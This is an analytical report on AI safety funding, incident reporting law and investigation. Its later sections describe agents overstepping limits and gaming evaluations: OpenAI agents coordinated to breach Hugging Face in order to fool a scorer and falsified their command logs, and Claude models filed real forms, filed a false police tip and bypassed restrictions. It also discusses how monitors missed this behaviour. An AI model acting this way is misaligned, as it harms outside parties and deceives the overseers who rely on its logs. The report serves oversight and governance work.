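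AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff and tests frontier models itself, so most of its management work is paid for through salaries. Its grants go to work it can't do as easily in-house, so they don't show that it holds the solution view. Funders often specialise like this, and one with a lopsided portfolio may believe that others are covering the rest.

The £27 million comes from a coalition, not from AISI alone. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million. Schmidt Sciences also contributes, as do UK Research and Innovation, the government's main science funding agency, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research. Adding each partner's total to AISI's would count some money twice, and the coalition hasn't published how much the two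 government agencies contributed. ARIA has also committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, its own programme on formal guarantees. Including that would shift British public grants further towards the solution side.

In February the government expected a second round of the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute plans other academic grants.

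### Smaller and newer funders

Four more funders publish enough to place roughly, though none gives the detail that SFF does.

| Funder | Amounts | Where the money leans |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million across 27 AI safety grants in 2025; about $20 million expected in 2026 | Foundational academic research, so probably solution, but the project titles would need checking |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35 million across more than 820 grants since 2017; now closing | Small, early projects of every kind |
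| Transformative AI Fund | Seed grant of about $1 million; grants typically under $150,000 | Technical safety and governance |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing in 2025; about $250 million expected in 2026 | "AI resilience", mostly management |

The figures for Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and both 2026 amounts are its estimates. The figures for the Long-Term Future Fund and the Transformative AI Fund come from *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which presents the new fund as a partial successor to the old one. The average Long-Term Future Fund grant was a little over $40,000. The fund's closure will barely change the shares measured by money, but it could matter a lot to a theorist working alone or someone trying to start an incident database.

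The OpenAI Foundation could shift the balance more than any of the other funders. Its resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety fits neatly into the two-view table. The other areas aim to make society harder to damage, which is close to what Großmann asked for, and a funder who used only the table's seven rows would miss them.

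Classifying grants from public lists also gives too much weight to the funders who publish them. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the 2025 total for two less visible funders, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic, at about $90 million, more than twice SFF's round. It gives no number of grants for either.

Adding up grantees' announcements instead leads to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's supporters, and the money pays for both research and field-building. SFF's part was $0.92 million, most of it a matching pledge. Adding FAR.AI's total to the funders' own totals would count the same dollars twice.

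### What companies spend

Companies make some outside grants, and these are public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies in late 2023. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to AISI's Alignment Project and adds that it invests heavily in its own safety research, but doesn't say how much.

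By a rough estimate, this omission is large. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four leading companies. If each costs $500,000 a year, an assumption that may well be low, the companies spend about $187 million on salaries, before any spending on computing. That is more than half of what Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025. Much of the companies' money probably goes to safeguards and monitoring.

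An outside funder that wants a balanced field could therefore put most of its grants into theory and still hold a fairly even view of alignment. Coefficient Giving's portfolio may partly reflect this. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, made the related argument that philanthropy should pay for public goods before governments are ready to regulate, and that people "don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves.

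### Where outside money is thinnest

Incident learning gets the least funding. Based on this classification, no organisation in SFF's 2025 round appears to work mainly on recording or investigating incidents, and Coefficient Giving named the same gap in its own list. Some funding does reach this work, because general support can pay for investigations. METR and Redwood, which are both partly funded by grants, examined the Hugging Face break-in. But two research groups that investigate when a company invites them fall far short of a standing reporting system.

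Work on organisations' ability to act on warnings is nearly as scarce. SFF's $0.62 million went to one project that tracks what AI companies do about safety and another that supports whistleblowers. Both put outside pressure on organisations rather than improving their internal routines. Philanthropies have few ways to fund such improvements, since the organisations that need them are mostly rich companies and government departments.

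The third category is testing models again after release. METR and Palisade mostly study models before or around release, and much of their work is on capabilities. AISI's £4 million for systemic research is the clearest example of public funding for studying AI in real use, and it is less than a sixth of what the Alignment Project had.

Policy work received $11.09 million from SFF alone, but nearly all of it pays people to propose rules. Berger says government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and the officials who would have to revise those rules later get the least outside money.

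## Getting incidents reported

Incident learning gets the least outside funding of any work in the two-view table, and it can't begin until somebody outside the team involved hears that something went wrong. Those reports matter more under the management view than under the solution view. If nobody can guarantee in advance how a system will behave, people have to find out how it fails and correct it, and each developer sees only its own failures. Someone working towards a solution would also find the reports useful, mostly as evidence of how training carries over to new situations, but could do much of the research without them.

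AI incidents currently become public haphazardly. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and AI firms' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts that Google's model Gemini broke into three outside companies during a cybersecurity test by guessing login details and using information it had found on the web. Google took nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

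Anyone building a reporting system has to decide what counts as an incident, whether to include near misses, how serious an event must be to require a report, how soon the report is due, who receives it, and how to protect the person who makes it.

### Defining an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused real-world harm, as well as near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. It adds that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025.

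The other way is to start from what the system did. In October 2026 three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's central term, the control incident, as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so gets past its operator's limits, including those meant to keep people in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if an attacker was mainly responsible, for instance by hiding instructions in text that the agent read.

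The two definitions cover different events. An agent breaking out of its test environment without affecting anything outside it is a near miss under the harm-based definition and a full incident under the behaviour-based one. A chatbot giving dangerous medical advice within its operator's rules is an incident only under the harm-based definition. Victims and journalists can see harm but not logs, so they can realistically use only the harm-based definition, while developers can apply the behaviour-based one before any harm occurs. A funder or regulator who takes the management view needs both. Much of what Großmann worries about, such as agents flooding a public body with filings, involves no agent breaking its operator's rules.

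The case for including near misses is that they are more common than disasters and reveal many of the same weaknesses. GovAI's first recommendation is to make reporting them mandatory. The federal guidance defines a control near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, and sets up channels for sharing these with the three agencies.

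The main objection is that a company running millions of agent sessions could produce more near-miss reports than any agency could read. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" also leaves a lot to the judgement of the person filling in the form. A rule could limit the volume by requiring reports of serious incidents within days and of near misses in periodic batches, with counts by type and a few cases described in detail. That would probably lose some information, but it would be far better than the current situation, where companies don't report most near misses to anyone outside.

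### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act are in force. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta compare the four. The EU act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). DLA Piper (2025) sets out the act's definition of a serious incident and notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined.

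| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duty since August 2025 |
| Threshold | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Essentially the same as California's | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment |
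| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state agency that monitors incidents | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Training, testing and internal use | No general exclusion, but deception in a test meant to provoke it doesn't count | Essentially the same as California's | Unreleased models may be covered; the reach into testing is disputed |
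| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Below the threshold, officials said | Probably below it | OpenAI notified the AI Office; whether it had to is disputed |

The break-in of July 2026 is a good test of these rules because it was serious and well documented but caused almost none of the harm the laws count. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, but nobody died or was hurt. California's threshold depends mostly on injury or catastrophe, which is probably why officials there said the event fell below it. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in any of the three state laws. Having a 72-hour deadline rather than a 15-day one makes no difference when nobody is required to report the event.

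OpenAI did notify the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient, and that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this event was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether even this event was reportable, since the attack caused none of the harms in the act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

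Whether an incident must be reported depends on how much damage it caused. If two agents escaped through the same security hole and only one reached a hospital's servers, only that escape would clearly trigger a report, even though both would be equally useful for learning how agents escape.

GovAI's second recommendation is that the rules cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, where most of this year's breakouts occurred. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume the EU act ignores models they never release, but the legal experts Soares interviewed were unsure how far the EU's powers extend into testing. Writing these settings into the law would settle the question with little downside.

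*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a further gap in New York's RAISE Act. The Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, so it can miss a cheap model that somebody has turned into an agent with access to a bank account. It also relies on developers to report incidents, but they often can't see what happens to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties along the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. They also warn that there is no standard for what an incident report should contain, so reports from different companies may not be comparable.

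### The federal process

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The Trump administration began asking for reports in October 2026, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed visa applications on the department's live website. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), this episode prompted the first action of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which told companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

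The force described reporting as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It did warn that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting a few days later, the force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents. Michael has since threatened to use export controls against companies that don't cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*).

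The three agencies published their guidance the day after that meeting. It defines terms carefully, but companies can choose whether to follow it, and the federal government's broad demand has no written rule behind it. An obvious next step would be to put the demand in a written rule that uses the agencies' definitions. Until then, a company deciding whether to report a minor event has to guess how officials would react if it reported the event and if they found out later.

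### What Anthropic chose to disclose

Companies can also voluntarily share information with each other or the government. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes this from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how they used the agreement unclear.

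The fullest public example is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. It groups the behaviour of its Claude models into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
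- using link-shortening services to get past limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

The visa applications belong to the second category. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department site and submitted it there. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

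In another case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site and filed a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic described most of the behaviour it disclosed as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic said it was changing its training, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

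None of this would have met California's threshold, so the law did not require Anthropic to disclose it. The disclosure also shows the limits of voluntary reporting, because Anthropic chose the categories and judged for itself that the effects were minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but as a result the public learned the number of visa applications and the response to the murder tip from the State Department and the police.

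The police also complained about the delay, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) puts at two months. The model filed the tip on 18 July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have covered that period, and would give a company that rarely searches its logs more time than one that searches every day. OpenAI's delay came after discovery. When it found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short deadline would have addressed the delay in the Australian case, but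 the Philadelphia case calls for a legal duty to search for incidents.

### Protecting those who report, and the example of aviation

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that it would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. The EU's reporting template addresses this legal risk only lightly, by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

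GovAI recommends pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a similar proposal and also suggests that developers joining voluntary schemes pay a deposit, which they get back in stages if they take part in good faith. A safe harbour could let a company escape liability for real damage simply by reporting it. Protecting only the contents of the report would be safer, because victims could still sue over the event using other evidence.

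Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

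NASA removes names from reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though crimes and accidents aren't covered. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, and have sent over two million since 1976. US civil aviation has about 1,200 accidents a year, so there are around 80 reports for each accident.

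AI developers could fairly easily copy the practice of reporting incidents to a neutral body, and a government or foundation could pay for one. In the EU, by contrast, the office that receives reports is part of the Commission, which can also fine the companies that send them.

The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters who saw the event themselves and fear for their own licences. In AI, a few companies hold nearly all the logs, and they fear lawsuits and lost customers, which NASA-style immunity from regulatory penalties wouldn't prevent. Removing names would also hide little, because only a handful of firms could have filed a report about a frontier agent escaping a cybersecurity test. Pilots usually know about a mistake within minutes, whereas Anthropic took more than two months to notice the Philadelphia tip. Matias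 and Zhang also warn that training can reward models for misleading the people who investigate them.

Individual employees are the closest match to pilots. An engineer who reports a problem seen in a log could lose their job, and a confidential channel to a neutral body would let them report it without the company's approval. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but keeping their identities secret would protect them much more than a rule against firing them.

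### Public databases

People outside the companies keep their own lists. The AI Incident Database, the best known, had more than 2,000 reports by 2024, though several reports can describe the same event. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It listed 44 by June 2026 and scored each for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 of them, the agent did both.

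These lists are useful for finding examples but poor for measuring how often things go wrong. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the few independent databases rely mainly on news reports and other public accounts. Journalists favour striking, visible stories, so a deepfake of a politician is more likely to be listed than an agent that quietly deletes the wrong files at an insurance company. The 25 in 44 is probably skewed too, because an agent that hides its tracks makes a better story, and a more interesting research finding, than one that only overreaches, so it isn't an estimate of how often misbehaving agents are deceptive.

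Voluntary disclosure adds another bias. A company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will have more entries in a public database than one that doesn't look. A funder or journalist who ranks developers by number of entries would punish the behaviour that managing alignment most depends on.

### When more reports are good news

The number of reports depends on how many failures happened, what share the developer detected and what share of those it reported. The figures below are invented and cover one developer over two years, with its models doing the same amount of work each year.

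| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that happened | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share detected | 10% | 50% |
| Share of detected failures reported | 40% | 80% |
| Reports | 40 | 240 |

Reports rise sixfold while failures fall by 40%, so anyone who sees only the number of reports would conclude that the models had become much more dangerous.

An outsider could estimate the number of failures from the 240 reports, but the estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. If the developer caught only 30% of failures in the second year, 240 reports would imply 1,000 failures and no improvement. If it caught 70%, there were about 430. The developer can estimate the rate by planting known failures in its logs and counting how many its monitors find. It can also run its new search over the old logs, which is the most direct way to tell whether a rise in reports comes from the models or from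 the new search.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic did something close to this. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff found a fourth case in transcripts that the first search had missed, so the count rose by a third because of an event from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

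That last result is more informative than the count of four because it comes with the size of the search. An estimate of how many planted cases the same search would have caught would make it stronger still, particularly since one Claude model was checking the work of others. A reporting rule could require both figures alongside every count.

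## Investigating incidents and using the findings

After a company reports an incident, somebody has to work out why it happened and whether it could happen again. That means keeping the records, giving investigators access to them, establishing causes, publishing the findings, fixing the problem, checking the fix, and turning the lessons into tests and research questions. The Hugging Face break-in is the best example for tracing these steps, because OpenAI and a small outside team from METR and Redwood Research published separate accounts of it on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's account is 37 pages long and the outside team's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

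### Keeping the evidence

The main evidence in an agent incident is the transcripts, which record each agent's commands, their results and the agent's written reasoning. The transcripts from July had no times for individual actions, and most had lost some activity when the agents' virtual machines reset. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had to reconstruct the times. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the agents' improvised message board.

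In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had also deliberately falsified the recorded result of a command. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique but could not rule out subtler cases. Agents also tried to rewrite earlier entries but seem to have failed, because the logs they could edit were not the ones that OpenAI kept. Any developer could make it a rule to keep logs that agents cannot edit, since this takes little effort and protects every later step of an investigation.

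The model behind an incident is also evidence. OpenAI locked away the weights of the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. This made sense as containment, but it meant the outside investigators could not run the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. An isolated environment where vetted people can question a locked-down model would allow investigation while keeping the model contained.

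### Six days at OpenAI

The outside team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied computing that they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for six days in all.

The extra visits changed what the investigators found. They began with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the second visit, which OpenAI later estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, some of them duplicates, bringing the total to about 1,300. It chose these with a simple search that the investigators could check. The investigators discovered only then that agents had falsified records, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. If they had stopped after two days, the public would probably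 not have learned about the falsified records from them.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked the investigators to add the last question. The terms excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI also set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators wrote that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

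### What the agents were after

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation on separate tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things Cotra had wrong before the investigation, including the agents' goals. She had assumed they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had worked out within hours how to produce a correct answer to any task in the test.

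The agents thought they had to avoid being caught, because they had read the published paper about the test and believed an automated scorer would check how they got each answer. Most attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn enough about the scorer to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got their answers, so they could have received full marks by simply submitting them.

The figures behind this are rough, because an AI system labelled the agents' motives and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the system labelled 97 as interested in the scorer. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

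The right fix depends on the agents' motive. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mostly describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions, though OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, also covers the agents' worries about the scorer. If agents want answers, a developer can hide the answers better. If they want to fool the scorer, hiding answers does little, and the developer has to worry about every task where a model forms beliefs about how it will be judged.

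The agents' willingness to help each other was also new to Cotra. Some risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, with no benefit to their own task. Tests that run one agent at a time can't reveal this behavior.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Giving agents an obvious channel for reporting problems would be an easy experiment.

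In Cotra's personal view, the incident was more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to an AI takeover. That estimate depends on how much more ambitious and secretive later agents become. The investigators found only weak and rare attempts to hide from people, which suggests that these agents' aims were still fairly narrow. Cotra worries that agents with the same abilities would have been much harder to catch if they had been trying to fool humans instead of a scorer.

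### What the limits left open

The investigation did not establish how training produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nearly all the data came from 7–13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July. The investigators therefore couldn't say whether any agent managed to rewrite its records after that period.

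The investigators also had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents to read most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The agents reading the material made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Having another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

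### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's report covers the months that the outside team could not. It shows that people at the company had several warnings before the attack.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the response in July did not know about the board |
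| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity test and its message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, kept its storage, blocked known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity led responders to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

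Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped it validate key findings. But nobody independent has published an explanation of why staff who saw the warnings let the tests continue. For anyone who holds the management view, that is at least as important as the agents' motives, because the same people and routines will still be there after the model is replaced.

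### Access like an accident investigator's

Critics objected to calling an inquiry independent when the company under investigation chooses the dates, helps set the questions, can delete text and decides whether to invite the investigators back. Some want outside investigators to have the access and editorial control that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, and want legislation to require this if companies won't agree.

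The board is a federal agency, separate from the aviation regulator, that investigates transport accidents and can compel people to produce evidence. Airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations because they know their equipment best, but the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. The US Department of Transportation must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days but can reject them. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages, so the board explains accidents and leaves the courts to assign blame.

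An equivalent body for AI could have examined the warnings in May and June and published its findings without asking OpenAI. It would have found causes harder to establish than aviation investigators do, because they can draw on a century of engineering to explain why a part failed, while nobody has a comparable account of why a training run produces a particular behaviour. Much of the evidence would also be trade secrets. OpenAI, for example, removed some details about how the main model was trained. A public body could read this material in confidence and publish its conclusions, but it would have to recruit investigators from a small group of people, many of whom work for the companies. The federal guidance from October is voluntary, so it can't force a company to open its logs.

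METR has proposed something less formal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see what changes. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. That division seems right, because other companies need to know within days how agents got out, but an explanation of why they tried is worth a longer wait.

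Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR that goes further than OpenAI's. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information. But the access depends on the company's consent, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

### Causes need experiments

Anthropic's inquiry into its four cases of unauthorised access shows why investigators need to run the model. Someone had mistakenly left the cybersecurity test environments connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation.

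Anthropic then reran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Making it clearer that the environment was real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The third model, an internal one, had originally stopped when it realised the systems were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

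Fixing the internet connection would have prevented all of these incidents, but the models behaved differently enough to need different remedies. Clearer statements of what a test covers would probably help with Opus 4.7, but would do little for a model that explains away anything inconvenient. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it wrote.

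*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on investigating models' behaviour, warns of the opposite mistake, which is to treat a harmful act as enough to show misalignment. It argues that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. But Anthropic started with the benign explanation and had to abandon it, so investigators who can't rerun a model should be cautious about either conclusion.

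### Checking the fix

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it. OpenAI is also isolating its test environments more strictly, rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

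OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is partly based on behavior they were tuned to catch. Responders also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, they traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue.

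On the same cybersecurity test, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. That is good evidence for extending those protections to internal tests, but weaker evidence about whether the new training has changed how models behave without them.

When Anthropic checked its monitors against its own incidents, a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. Hiding the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, though, since the same monitor caught the internal model only because that model's written reasoning described the harm it had caused. Running the monitor on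 each transcript both with and without the reasoning would be more sensible, if a developer can afford it.

Anthropic then turned the incidents into tests for other models. It ran each model 150 times in a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rates may be a poor guide to what they would do in a real system.

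### A patch or a general lesson

OpenAI's response on 5 July is the clearest example of an inadequate patch. Staff blocked the routes they knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board by a different method and regained internet access. The repair fixed a particular weakness but left the agents just as inclined to look for others.

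Investigators can ask of any incident whether the behaviour would come back if they fixed only the flaw that allowed it. If an agent deletes files because a script gave it the wrong folder, correcting the script will probably prevent a repeat. If the agent looks for ways around whatever blocks it, that tendency matters more than the software flaw it happened to use.

Similar incidents at several companies are further evidence of a general cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. One likely common factor is tasks that agents can't complete honestly. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message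 board. Deleting those tasks would fix only that test. Persistent agents need an acceptable way to give up, in ordinary office work as well as in tests.

A second candidate is cheating during training. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had rewarded some of them. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack and found that none of its eight production models attacked, while a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. OpenAI's result is a correlation within one model's history, and Anthropic's comes from a simulation with easy exploits, so neither is conclusive. But they have different weaknesses and support the same explanation, which makes this one of the better research leads from the summer's incidents.

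Investigators are scarce, and even one brief inquiry used $400,000 of computing, so most incidents will get a patch and a short note. It makes sense to save the longer inquiries for behaviour that returns after a fix or appears in more than one developer's models, and for cases where the first explanation doesn't fit the transcripts.

### What a researcher seeking a solution would want recorded

Someone trying to solve alignment mostly wants to know how training produced the behaviour, which the outside inquiry at OpenAI had to leave out. Answering that question requires records from long before the incident: copies of the model saved at intervals during training, the tasks and rewards it received, and how often the behaviour appeared at each stage.

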